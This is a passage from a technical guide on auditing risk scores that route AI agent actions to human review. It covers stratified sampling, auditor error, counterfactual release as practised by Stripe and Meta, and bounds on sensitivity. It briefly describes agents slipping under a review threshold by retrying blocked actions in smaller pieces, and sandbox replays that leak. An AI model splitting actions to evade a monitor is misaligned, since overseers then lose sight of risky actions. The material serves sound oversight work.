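With a fixed budget, an operator can often estimate harm more precisely by using *stratified sampling* instead of a simple random sample. This method divides the low-scored actions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If harm is more common in some strata, the operator can audit a larger share of the actions in those strata and use weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

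Suppose 9,000 of the low-scored actions score just below the threshold and contain 120 of the 200 harms, while the other 81,000 contain the remaining 80. The best way to split a fixed number of audits between these two strata is Neyman allocation, which makes the sample from each stratum proportional to N × S, where N is the number of actions in the stratum and S is the spread of their outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with harm rate p, S = √(p(1 − p)).

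| Stratum | Actions | Harmful | N × S | Audits | Weight per harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 9,000 | 120 | 1,032 | 433 | 20.8 |
| Further below | 81,000 | 80 | 2,544 | 1,067 | 75.9 |

The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is the sum of the N × S column divided by the square root of the number of audits: 3,577 ÷ √1,500, or about 92 harms. A simple random sample of 1,500 actions has a standard error of about 109, and would need about 2,100 audits to match the stratified sample. Most of the gain comes from splitting the audits unevenly across the strata, since auditing 1 in 60 actions in every stratum would still give a standard error of about 109.

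The allocation puts more than two thirds of the audits in the stratum where harm is rarer, because that stratum is much larger. Even so, the auditors would expect to find only one harm there, and they would have a 35% chance of finding none, in which case the estimate would omit 80 of the 200 harms.

The operator also can't calculate S until it knows the rates of harm. Farahat recommends a pilot audit of 150 to 300 records, followed by a larger audit allocated using the pilot's results. If the pilot found no errors in a stratum, S would be zero and the formula would allocate no further audits to it, however many actions it contained. Farahat therefore uses the rule of three to set a minimum error rate of 3 ÷ n for a stratum where n pilot audits found no errors.

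Pilots of this size worked in Farahat's data because the errors were common. In most groups, employers marked as remote more than 2% of the postings that the model hadn't labeled remote, and in one group 26%. At the running example's rate of 1 in 450, a pilot of 300 has about an even chance of finding no harm. An operator would do better to begin with several hundred audits in each large stratum, or to estimate rough rates from past incidents and accept a less efficient split of the audits. A bad guess at the rates makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every stratum has some audits and the weights match the probabilities that the operator used.

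### Why rare, very large harms escape

So far each harm has counted equally. To estimate the total loss in dollars, the operator would add up L ÷ π over the audited actions, where L is the loss from each one. This works well if losses are of similar size but fails if a few losses make up most of the total.

Suppose 199 of the 200 harmful low-scored actions cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. The true total is about $10.2 million. A random audit of 1,500 actions has a 59 in 60 chance of missing the $10 million loss, and the estimate will then be around $200,000. Otherwise, the auditors find the loss, give it a weight of 60 and estimate a total of more than $600 million. The estimate is correct on average over many audits, but no single audit would come close, and the standard error is about $77 million.

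A larger sample doesn't help until it includes nearly every action. To have a 95% chance of finding the one loss, the operator would have to audit 95% of the actions, or 85,500. If such losses happen once in every million actions, the operator would need about 3 million audits for the same chance of seeing one. Even if 1,500 audits find no harm, by the rule of three they can't exclude 180 losses of $10 million each, or $1.8 billion in total.

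Stratification can help if the operator has recorded something that identifies the dangerous actions. For example, the operator could audit every low-scored action that touched a production database, which would give those actions a weight of 1. But the stakes estimate often already uses such features. A very large loss with a low score is therefore likely to come from an action whose recorded features looked harmless, and that action would be in the large stratum where few actions are audited. Apart from random sampling, an operator can also audit the actions whose outcomes would most narrow the possible range of harm.

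### When auditors make mistakes

An auditor may fail to recognise harm, or see harm where there is none. Let h be the true share of low-scored actions that are harmful, a the share of harmful actions that the auditor recognises, and b the share of harmless ones that the auditor wrongly calls harmful. The share of audited actions that the auditor calls harmful is then, on average,

r = a × h + b × (1 − h), which gives h = (r − b) ÷ (a − b).

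If auditors recognise 80% of harmful actions and never raise a false alarm, the three harms found in 1,500 audits imply an estimated 225 harmful low-scored actions (180 ÷ 0.8). The estimated sensitivity then falls from 69% to 64%.

False alarms distort the result more than misses do, because almost all of the audited actions are harmless. If auditors wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful, about 1.5 of the three harms they report will be false. The formula then gives about 113 harmful actions instead of 225. False alarms are easier to remove, though, because the operator can have a second expert recheck only the three actions that the auditors called harmful. Finding misses would mean rechecking the other 1,497.

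To estimate a, the operator could plant actions it knows are harmful, much as Elmer and colleagues mixed 30 recovered patients into the cases their specialists judged. If an auditor recognises 24 of 30 planted actions, the estimate of a is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 61% to 92%. From this uncertainty alone, the estimated number of harmful actions could range from about 195 to 293. Planted harms may also be easier to recognise than real ones, which would make the estimate of a too high.

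Another method is to have two people audit the same actions independently. Suppose that in a larger audit one person finds 12 harms and the other finds 10, with 8 found by both. The first person recognised 8 of the second person's 10, which suggests that a is 80% and that the sample contains about 15 harms. This assumes that the harms one person misses are no more likely to be missed by the other, so the total will be too low if some harms are so well hidden that both people tend to miss them.

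Independent readers often disagree. In Farahat's audit, a language model and a person read the postings separately and agreed on only 67% to 73% of them. Most disagreements were about definitions, such as whether a job with some days at home counts as remote, and a written rule settled them. An operator's auditors would probably disagree similarly about whether a confusing email or an hour of lost work counts as harm.

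Farahat also tried to save the person's time by having them check only a random sample of the postings that the model had classed as on-site or uninformative. The person overturned none of the 38 decisions that mattered, but by the rule of three, the error rate could still be nearly 8%. An operator that has a language model do most of its auditing would need a person to check a much larger sample, particularly if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the scorer.

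Auditors sometimes can't tell from the evidence whether an action was harmful. Farahat marks unclear records "undetermined" and reports the results under two assumptions about them. An operator could likewise estimate sensitivity twice, counting all of its undetermined actions first as harmless and then as harmful. With weights of 60, if the auditors find three harmful actions and can't decide on ten others, the estimated sensitivity could be anywhere from 34% to 69%, before allowing for chance.

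### How medicine, law, banking and tax do it

Several other fields examine cases that their own screening has passed, and they choose those cases in different ways.

Doctors usually offer a prostate biopsy only to men with a high blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) or an abnormal physical examination, so they learn little about cancer in other men. In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which enrolled 18,882 men to test a drug, researchers planned a biopsy after seven years for every man without a cancer diagnosis. According to *Associations Between Polymorphisms in Genes Related to Oxidative Stress and DNA Repair*, a genetic study that used the trial's data, each biopsy took at least six tissue samples. To guard against reading errors, a local and a central pathologist both examined the samples, and a referee resolved disagreements.

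In the placebo group, 2,950 men had the final biopsy after seven years with no abnormal examination and no PSA level above 4.0, then a common threshold. Of these, 449 (15.2%) had cancer. The share was 6.6% even among men with PSA levels of 0.5 or less, and 26.9% among those just below the threshold. *Getting It Right* reports that more than half of the men found to have cancer in the placebo group had normal PSA tests and examinations throughout the trial. By that count, the two tests together had a sensitivity below 50%.

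The trial's results also differ sharply from those of an earlier study, discussed by Cronin and Vickers, that tried to correct for missing biopsies. That study reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for PSA in men under 60, apparently with no false negatives at PSA levels below 0.9. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one false negative would have reduced the AUROC to 0.78, and estimate from the trial's data that there might have been well over 100. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, the AUROC in the trial itself was 0.68, but the men in the trial were older, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

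The audit's result also depends on what counts as harm. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays a warning that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant. Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, and PSA ranked those better, with an AUROC of 0.75. An operator that counts every trivial error as a harm could similarly conclude that its score misses most harm, even though the score catches most serious harm.

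Lawyers use the same procedure as an audit of low-scored actions to check document searches. In a large lawsuit, software may sort millions of documents into those that are probably relevant and those that lawyers will never read. An *elusion test* draws a random sample from the unread documents and measures the share that are relevant, called the elusion rate. A low elusion rate doesn't show that the software found most of the relevant documents. If 3 documents in a sample of 1,500 are relevant, the rate is only 0.2%, but in a set of 90,000 unread documents that implies an estimated 180 relevant ones. Software that found 400 relevant documents would have found about 69% of the total, while software that found only 40 would have found about 18%. Similarly, if an operator reports only the rate of harm among low-scored actions, readers can't tell what share of all harmful actions received high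 scores.

Banks that monitor payments for money laundering often sample only the cases just below the alert threshold. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes how U.S. Bank did this from 2007 to April 2012. The bank had limited the number of alerts its software could generate, and staff investigated a sample of alerts immediately below the limits. In the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed led to a report of suspicious activity. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the share that should have led to a report at more than 25% and as much as 80%.

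A test of this kind is a good way to decide whether to lower a threshold, but it can't measure sensitivity. In the running example, auditors who sampled only the 9,000 actions near the threshold would find that 1.3% were harmful. Applying that rate to all 90,000 low-scored actions would give 1,200 harms, and counting only the harms near the threshold would give 120. The true number is 200, because harm is rarer, but not absent, further below the threshold. The rate may have fallen in the same way at U.S. Bank. When the bank later reanalysed six months of transactions without the limits, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about 9 for every 100 alerts. The periods and methods differ, so the drop from 50% is only suggestive.

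Actions scored just below the review threshold are still worth watching, because people who learn where a threshold is can stay under it. Money launderers may split a large deposit into several small ones, a practice known as smurfing. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) tested whether launderers knew a bank's confidential threshold and found that the pattern of transactions didn't change when the bank moved it. An AI agent could also stay under a threshold without intending to, if it responds to a blocked action by trying several smaller ones. An operator could run the same test as the study by comparing the distribution of scores before and after changing the review threshold.

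An operator that controls its own audit can stop it when the results are bad. After U.S. Bank got its results, some employees wanted to lower the alert thresholds, which would have required more investigators. The bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed an ongoing problem. An operator could make it harder to stop an audit for this reason by committing in advance to a sample size and a publication date, and by giving the audit to people who don't run the scoring system.

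Tax authorities combine random and targeted audits. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most of its ordinary audits because something about a return looks wrong. Its National Research Program instead examines a stratified random sample, which includes returns that look normal. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that scores returns for ordinary audits. It also adjusts its estimates upwards for income that examiners fail to detect. An operator could likewise use one random sample both to test its score and to retrain it, provided it tests the retrained score on actions it kept out of the training data.

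### The case for checking unflagged records

Many checks of AI-generated labels examine only the cases the AI flags, which Farahat argues can hide the errors that matter most. A language model labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. When it labeled a posting remote, the posting's text supported the label about 95% of the time, so the model would have easily passed a check of only those postings. But it missed 2,637 of the 4,787 postings (55%) that employers had marked as remote.

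Within groups of similar jobs, the remote postings that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it detected. The model tended to detect remote work when a short posting mentioned it near the top and to miss it in long postings, which were often for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of misses in each group the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the error in this estimate disappeared.

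The 55% should be read with care, because the model saw only the title and description but was checked against a box that employers ticked. Among the missed postings that Farahat audited, about 27% said in the text that the job was remote, and 51% said nothing about where the work took place. Much of the shortfall therefore came from missing information rather than poor reading. When an operator's auditors record a missed harm, they should note whether the relevant information was missing or misread.

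Farahat addressed this by auditing 650 postings from both the flagged and unflagged groups. The largest stratum contained about 28,500 unflagged postings with no remote-work keyword. Readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that at most 0.9% of the stratum was remote, which could still be about 250 postings.

The argument rests on one dataset and one main language model, and Farahat shows that it doesn't always hold. If the misses are random and what is being labeled is rare, wrongly flagged cases can distort an estimated pay gap more than missed ones do. An operator that wants to know its score's sensitivity still needs to count the misses. The pay difference is a reason to record the size of each harm as well as its presence. If the harms a score misses are larger than the ones it catches, a score that catches 67% of harms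 by number could catch a far smaller share of the total harm.

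## Counterfactual evaluation of blocked and corrected actions

Low-scored actions run without review, so random audits can later check whether they caused harm. High-scored actions often lack usable outcomes because a reviewer may block or change them. A blocked action causes no loss, so a correct high score can look like a false alarm in the incident records.

Corrected actions are easier to misread than blocked ones because a changed version of the action ran. Say an agent proposes deleting a folder of old invoices, and the reviewer tells it to make a backup first. The deletion removes 300 invoices that the accounts team still needs, and the team restores them in ten minutes. The original high score was for a deletion without a backup, so comparing it with the ten-minute loss makes it look far too high. The operator can avoid this mistake by scoring and recording both the proposed action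 and the one that ran, and using the loss to judge only the second score.

*Counterfactual evaluation* estimates how a score or a review policy would have performed if the operator had made different decisions. It is most reliable when the operator makes some of those decisions at random. Meta has added review to a random half of its riskiest code changes, and Stripe has released a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise have blocked.

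### Meta's trial of extra review

Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, tested extra review on the riskiest 5% of code changes at Meta. They ranked the changes by Meta's Diff Risk Score, a language model's estimate of the chance that a change will cause an incident in live systems. Over five weeks, they randomly assigned 7,981 changes to ordinary review and 7,813 to a new procedure in which software assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code. Code authors could clear the warning with an approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a plan for undoing the change safely. Those who tried to go ahead without either had to give a reason.

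| Measure | Relative difference with extra review |
|---|---|
| Share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Share of changes that authors abandoned | +13.09% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Time from first version to completion | +0.45% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No clear difference |

These are relative differences. For example, if 20% of changes fell below the threshold under ordinary review, about 21.9% would with extra review.

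The trial is good evidence that the procedure changed how authors and reviewers behaved and took little extra time, but it doesn't establish that the procedure prevented incidents. A lower final score could mean that the code became safer, or only that it changed in ways that lowered the score. Authors had some incentive to lower the score without making the code safer, because a change that scored below the threshold no longer needed the extra approval. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the final score is a model's output and that the improvements may not lead to fewer incidents.

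To find out, Meta would have to compare the number of incidents in the two groups. If 1% of the changes under ordinary review caused an incident, a trial of this size would have about a 95% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in that rate, the trial would need nearly 150,000 changes in each group, about 19 times as many.

It's also unclear which part of the procedure mattered. A later trial put all 5,372 changes through the new procedure but used an improved method to choose reviewers for half of them. Those reviewers commented 9.94% more, but there was no detectable difference in how many changes ended below the threshold. Authors in the first trial may therefore have responded mainly to the warning, a possibility Paraspatki and colleagues also raise. The later trial was smaller, though, and could have missed a modest effect.

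An operator of AI agents could copy this design without removing any safeguard. It could send a random half of its high-scored actions to a second reviewer and compare the harm that follows in each half. The difference would measure how much harm the second review prevents, but not how much would occur with no review at all.

### How Stripe releases payments it would have blocked

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and blocks those that its fraud model scores as too risky. A blocked payment can't lead to a dispute, so Stripe can't tell from its records whether the payment was fraudulent. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from 2018, explains how Stripe dealt with this. The practice is older than the talk, since Manapat had outlined it in the abstract for a 2015 talk with the same title. It has five steps:

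1. The model scores the payment, and the system notes what the usual rule would do, such as block anything above 50.
2. If the rule would block the payment, the system draws a random number and releases the payment with a set probability, such as 5%.
3. The system logs the score, the release probability, the decision under the usual rule and the decision it actually took.
4. Stripe waits for cardholders to dispute fraudulent payments.
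5. Analysts set aside the payments that stayed blocked and weight each of the others by one divided by its probability of going through.

Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments.

| Score | Payments | Payments that went through | Frauds among them | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
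| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, so its sensitivity (which Stripe calls recall) is 89%. Its precision, the share of high-scored payments that are fraudulent, is 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%. Without the weights, an analyst would count 14,000 frauds, 4,000 of them scored above 50, and would underestimate the sensitivity as 29%.

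The system has to log the release probability at the time of the decision. If Stripe later reduced the release rate to 2% and an analyst applied the new weight of 50 to the old data, the 4,000 frauds would count as 200,000, twice the number of payments that scored above 50.

Releasing the same share at every score is wasteful because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing payments with a probability that falls as the score rises, so that most released payments are near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain. At a score of 100, Stripe might release one payment in 1,000 or 10,000. The company can set a budget for the fraud it lets through, such as $10,000 a month, and choose probabilities that stay within it.

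### Evaluating a new threshold from old data

The same records can test thresholds that Stripe has never used. Manapat's example has four payments that went through.

| Payment | Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| C | Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| D | 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Yes |

The fraudulent payments, B and D, have a total weight of 6. For each possible threshold, the analyst adds up the weights of the payments above it.

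| Block payments above | Total weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 (current rule) | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

On these figures, a threshold of 62 is better than one of 50 because it catches as much fraud and blocks no legitimate payments. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the calculation is the same for millions. An analyst can also use it to evaluate a new model by running the model on the stored payments. The analyst can test any number of candidates on the same weighted records, whereas an ordinary trial compares only the versions put into use.

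An operator of AI agents can do the same with its audit data. In the stratified audit described earlier, each harm found near the threshold represents 20.8 harmful actions, and each harm found further below represents 75.9. If the auditors find six harms near the threshold and one further below, they represent about 125 and 76 harmful actions. Adding the 400 found in review brings the total to 601, so the current threshold has a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 601, or 67%. Lowering the threshold to include the 9,000 nearest actions would raise the sensitivity to 525 ÷ 601, or 87%. Reviewers would look at 72 of the added actions for each harmful one, compared with 25 at present, and the operator could decide whether finding more harmful actions justifies the extra reviews.

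This estimate assumes that the agents would propose the same actions under the new threshold. That may be wrong, since an agent whose action is blocked often tries another approach, and the old data don't record what it would have tried.

Retries also affect the release probabilities. Manapat points out that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so the payments aren't independent, and recommends releasing or blocking the whole session together. Suppose an agent's task leads to five versions of the same risky command, each with a separate 5% chance of release. The chance that at least one runs is 23%. The operator should make one random draw per task and apply it to every version.

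Very large weights cause a different problem. Stripe's estimate of its sensitivity over a rolling 90-day window sometimes jumped sharply because of single payments it had released with a probability as low as 1 in 10,000. A payment released at that probability counted as 10,000 payments, so the estimate moved when the payment entered or left the window. Manapat suggests bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty, but when the rare, influential cases are missing from the data, it has the same weakness here as in Cronin and Vickers' simulations.

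### What Stripe says now

Stripe still modifies the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments", according to *Transaction risk prevention*, part of its current documentation. It does so to measure the false positive rate and recall of its models and to collect data for new ones. The documentation gives neither the size of the subset nor the probabilities, so outsiders can't tell how closely the current practice follows the one Manapat described. By default, Stripe now blocks payments with a score of 75 or above. The same documentation makes businesses responsible for fraudulent payments they accept, and it mentions no exception for payments whose scores Stripe has modified. An operator that released actions at random would likewise have to decide who is responsible for any resulting harm.

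Stripe's *How we built it* (2023) says the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, but doesn't explain how the company measured this. Releasing a random sample of blocked payments would be one way to get such a figure. The same article puts fraud at roughly 1 in 1,000 payments, so a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments that the system blocks. Even if the system caught every fraud, around half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

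### Why the second model looked worse

Manapat also describes what happens when a company retrains its model without correcting for blocked payments. The first fraud model did well in testing, so Stripe began using it to block payments. A year later, Stripe trained a second model with the same method and features on newer data. The second model did much worse, first in testing and then in use. Manapat thinks the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters adapting alone.

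This happened because the first model had changed the data. In the million-payment example, 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds score above 50. If Stripe blocks all of them, only the 10,000 that the first model missed remain in the records. An exact copy of the first model would catch none of these at the same threshold, so it would appear useless. A second model trained on the remaining data also learns mainly about the unusual frauds that the first model missed, and may fail to detect the common kinds that it blocked. Stripe solved this by including the released payments, with their weights, in both training and testing.

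An operator could make the same mistake by retraining its scorer on incidents. If reviewers block nearly every dangerous command to delete a production database, the few deletions that run will be ones they judged safe. A scorer trained on the outcomes of those deletions could then rate deleting production databases as harmless.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how far this kind of retraining can go wrong. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when borrowers respond to a bank's lending rules. Earlier work had shown that if the population doesn't react too strongly and the model's error measure is suitably smooth, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that best fits the data it produces. But that result assumes the bank learns every applicant's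 outcome, while in practice it learns only whether accepted applicants repay.

Their proof uses a very simple case, which is easiest to follow as a loan example. Each applicant has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and it predicts that an applicant will repay with probability

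1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θx)).

The lender accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

- If the lender knew every applicant's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0. The model would then give everyone a 50% chance of repaying, and the lender would accept them all.
- If θ starts above 0, the lender accepts only the applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on them pushes θ up to its maximum, B.

With B = 5, the retrained model gives 90% of the applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The lender keeps rejecting them, so later retraining can't correct the error. The two values of θ are as far apart as they can be. Since the applicants never react to the model, selective labels alone are enough to cause this failure.

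The proof shows that this can happen but not how large the error usually is, because it uses an extreme population and a model too limited to fit that population well even with full data. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times, with 100,000 observations in each round. Retraining on accepted applicants led to a model far from the one that full data would produce. A method that also used data from earlier rounds did almost as badly, so an operator probably can't solve the problem by keeping its old records.

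Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against the worst case within it. They prove a bound on how far the result can be from the stable model, and narrower ranges make the bound tighter. To set the ranges, the lender must know how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. With a fixed threshold, it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, they therefore estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so even a method designed for a fixed threshold can benefit from a little random release.

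### Doubly robust estimation

Inverse-probability weighting ignores everything the operator knows about cases that stayed blocked. *Doubly robust estimation* also uses a model's predictions for those cases:

estimated harmful cases = Σ mᵢ + Σ (Rᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the predicted probability that case i is harmful, and πᵢ is its probability of release. Yᵢ is 1 if the case is harmful and 0 otherwise, and Rᵢ is 1 if the operator released it and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds up the predictions for all cases, including the blocked ones. The second scales up the model's errors on the released cases to correct the total.

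Suppose that by chance Stripe releases 5,100 of the 100,000 high-scored payments instead of the expected 5,000, and 4,080 of them are fraudulent. Weighting gives 4,080 × 20 = 81,600 frauds, which is too high because Stripe released more payments than expected. Now suppose a crude model predicts an 80% chance of fraud for every high-scored payment. Its predictions for all 100,000 payments sum to 80,000. It also predicts 0.8 × 5,100 = 4,080 frauds among the released payments, which matches the number observed, so the correction is zero and the estimate is 80,000.

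The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the release probabilities are right. An operator that releases cases by lottery knows the probabilities, so a poor model can't bias the result, provided the operator trained the model on other cases. A good model makes the estimate more precise. In the payment example, adding the crude model to weighting alone cuts the standard error from about 1,230 frauds to about 550.

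The improvement is much smaller when harm is rare and hard to predict, as it is among low-scored agent actions. With 1,500 random audits of the 90,000 low-scored actions, weighting alone has a standard error of about 109 harms. Suppose a model could narrow all 200 harmful actions down to a group of 2,000 and correctly give each action in that group a 10% chance of harm. Adding its predictions would reduce the standard error only to 103. An operator with such a model would do better to use it as the stakes estimate, or to audit those 2,000 actions more heavily.

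The second form of protection matters more when people, rather than a lottery, decide which cases to release, because the operator then has to estimate the probabilities, and good predictions can make up for errors in those estimates. Lenders have long used one half of the method or the other to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, either by reweighting the accepted applicants or by extrapolating from them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes this practice, which is called *reject inference*. Both approaches normally assume that the outcomes are missing at random, as does the paper's own method. If a loan officer relied on information that isn't in the data, both the probabilities and the predictions could be wrong, and combining them wouldn't help.

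The method also doesn't solve the problem of a hard threshold. Where the release probability is zero, the second sum cannot correct the model, so the estimate is just the model's prediction. In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a doubly robust method became very inaccurate as retraining continued. They suggest that thresholds caused this by violating the method's assumptions.

### When releasing an agent's action is unacceptable

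Stripe can randomly let through some payments it would otherwise block because a fraudulent payment usually costs no more than a known amount. An AI agent's action may be impossible to undo, may do far more harm than anyone expected, and may harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

Suppose 300 of the 400 actions that reviewers blocked in the running example would have done harm. If the operator released a random 5%, or 20 actions, about 15 would do harm. At $200,000 each, the average loss in the earlier migration example, that would cost $3 million. If 15 of the 20 did harm, the 95% interval for the share of blocked actions that were harmful would be about 51% to 91%. With 200 harmful low-scored actions, the score's sensitivity would then be between 50% and 65%.

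The operator could get almost the same range for free. If it's confident that reviewers were right about at least half of the blocked actions, it can estimate that between 200 and 400 of them were harmful and that sensitivity is between 50% and 67%. The 1,500 audits of low-scored actions left a much wider range, from 43% to 92%. An operator that wants to know its score's sensitivity should therefore pay for more audits before it considers releasing anything dangerous.

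Releasing blocked actions is more informative about false alarms, because the only question there is whether those actions would have caused harm. There are four main alternatives to releasing a random sample of actions from the whole range of high scores.

| Substitute | What the operator observes | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Release only near the threshold | Real outcomes of borderline actions | Actions with higher scores follow the same pattern |
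| Replay in a sandbox | Effects on a copy of the system | The copy includes everything the action would have affected |
| Simulated consequences | A model's prediction of the effects | The model knows how real systems and people would respond |
| Expert judgement | Specialists' opinions | The specialists can recognise harm that the score misjudges |

**Releasing actions near the threshold** is the closest option to Stripe's method, and the operator can make it safer by releasing only actions that it has a tested way to undo. However, the results then apply only to borderline, reversible actions. To estimate the harm rate at higher scores, the operator needs an assumption like the one Valdrighi and colleagues use, such as a limit on how fast the rate changes with score. For instance, if 30% of actions at the threshold are harmful, and the rate changes by at most 2 percentage points per point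 of score, then between 10% and 50% of actions scored ten points higher are harmful. The operator can't confirm the 2-point limit from the released actions.

**Sandbox replay.** The operator saves a copy of the system as it was before the action, runs the blocked action on the copy and examines what changed. For the agent that tried to delete the wrong job from a shared cluster, a replay would show that the job belonged to a colleague, but not whether the colleague still needed it. Replay is best at detecting direct damage, such as lost records or broken programs. It's much weaker for an email, whose effects depend on how the recipient reacts, or for a security flaw that nobody has attacked yet.

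A replay can also do real harm if the copy isn't properly isolated, as Anthropic's 2026 incidents showed. An operator that replays its most dangerous actions should first check that the sandbox can't send anything out.

The operator can check how well replays match reality by replaying actions that ran and whose outcomes it knows from audits. If 30 of those actions did harm and the replay reproduces the harm in 24, replay detects about 80% of harmful actions, and the operator can correct its estimate as it would for auditors' mistakes. But these actions were either approved by reviewers or scored too low to be reviewed, so they may differ from the blocked ones, and replay may be better or worse at detecting harm in the kinds of action that reviewers stop.

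**Simulated consequences.** The operator can instead have a model predict what a blocked action would have done. This takes few resources and risks no harm, but two studies from 2026 give reason for caution. Schubert and colleagues' heart models, trained on catheterized patients, did worse than chance on untested patients, and Zhang and colleagues' simulation of agents depended on assumptions about how well each check works. A simulation can help an operator choose what to test next, but its predictions shouldn't count as labels until the operator has compared them with real outcomes for similar actions.

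Expert judgement can account for effects that a copy of the system leaves out, such as a customer's reaction. The cardiac arrest experts could recognise patients who would recover, but nobody could check most of their estimates for the patients who died. A reviewer's decision to block an agent's action is already an expert judgement, so a second expert's opinion adds most when that expert doesn't know the reviewer's decision or the action's score.

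These substitutes have different weaknesses, so an operator can apply several to the same blocked actions. Suppose the reviewers judged all 400 harmful, a sandbox replay finds harm in 330, and specialists who haven't seen the reviewers' verdicts find it in 300. If another 200 low-scored actions were harmful, the three estimates of sensitivity would be 67%, 62% and 60%. Results this close would suggest that the choice of substitute makes little difference to sensitivity. But the estimated number of false alarms among the blocked actions would range from 0 to 100, and only the real outcomes of comparable actions could narrow that range.

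## What can be concluded without a random audit

An operator that hasn't audited its low-scored actions at random can still put bounds on its score's sensitivity. Suppose that in the running example, the operator learns from incident tickets that 20 of the 90,000 low-scored actions were harmful. The total number of harmful low-scored actions could then be anywhere from 20 to 90,000. Reviewers found another 400 harmful actions among the high-scored ones, so the sensitivity must be between 400 ÷ 90,400, or 0.4%, and 400 ÷ 420, or 95%.

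These limits assume only that the existing labels are correct. They are an example of *partial identification*, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* extends bounds of this kind, which Charles Manski introduced in 1990. An operator with ten times as many actions, reviews and tickets of the same kind would get the same range. The range for the cardiac arrest patients was also wide because of the kind of data available rather than the amount.

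### Narrowing the range with assumptions

To get a narrower range, the operator has to assume something about the actions nobody examined. The table shows the effect of several assumptions in the example, where the true sensitivity is 67%.

| Assumption | Most harmful low-scored actions possible | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90,000 | 0.4% to 95% |
| Low-scored actions are harmful no more often than high-scored ones (4%) | 3,600 | 10% to 95% |
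| The rate of harm never rises as the score falls, so it is at most 2% below the threshold | 1,800 | 18% to 95% |
| Every harm costs at least $1,000, and agents caused at most $500,000 of losses | 500 | 44% to 95% |
| The operator traces at least one in 20 harms | 400 | 50% to 95% |

Each assumption raises the lower limit by capping the number of misses. The upper limit falls only when the operator finds more harms. To bring it down to 80%, for example, the operator would have to find 100 harmful low-scored actions.

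The assumptions about rates of harm seem mild, and the review records partly support them, since 12% of actions in the "very high" band are harmful compared with 2% in the "high" band. But a score that ranks labeled cases well may rank unlabeled ones badly, as happened with the heart models that Schubert and colleagues tested. The limit on total losses leaves out harms that don't appear in the accounts, such as leaked data. The tracing assumption narrows the range most, but the operator can't check it from its tickets.

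### Contraction

Comparing decision-makers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. In the bail example, judges differ in how many defendants they release, so a lenient judge's records include outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have detained. The method called contraction, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses those outcomes to compare a model with human judges:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate, and take all the defendants whom that judge released.
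2. Rank them by the model's estimate of risk.
3. Choose a target release rate, such as the rate of a stricter judge.
4. Remove the riskiest defendants until the number left matches the target rate.
5. Count the failures among those left, and divide by the number of defendants the lenient judge decided on.

If the lenient judge decided N cases and released R defendants, and the target rate is r, the number to remove is

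(1 − r) × N − (N − R).

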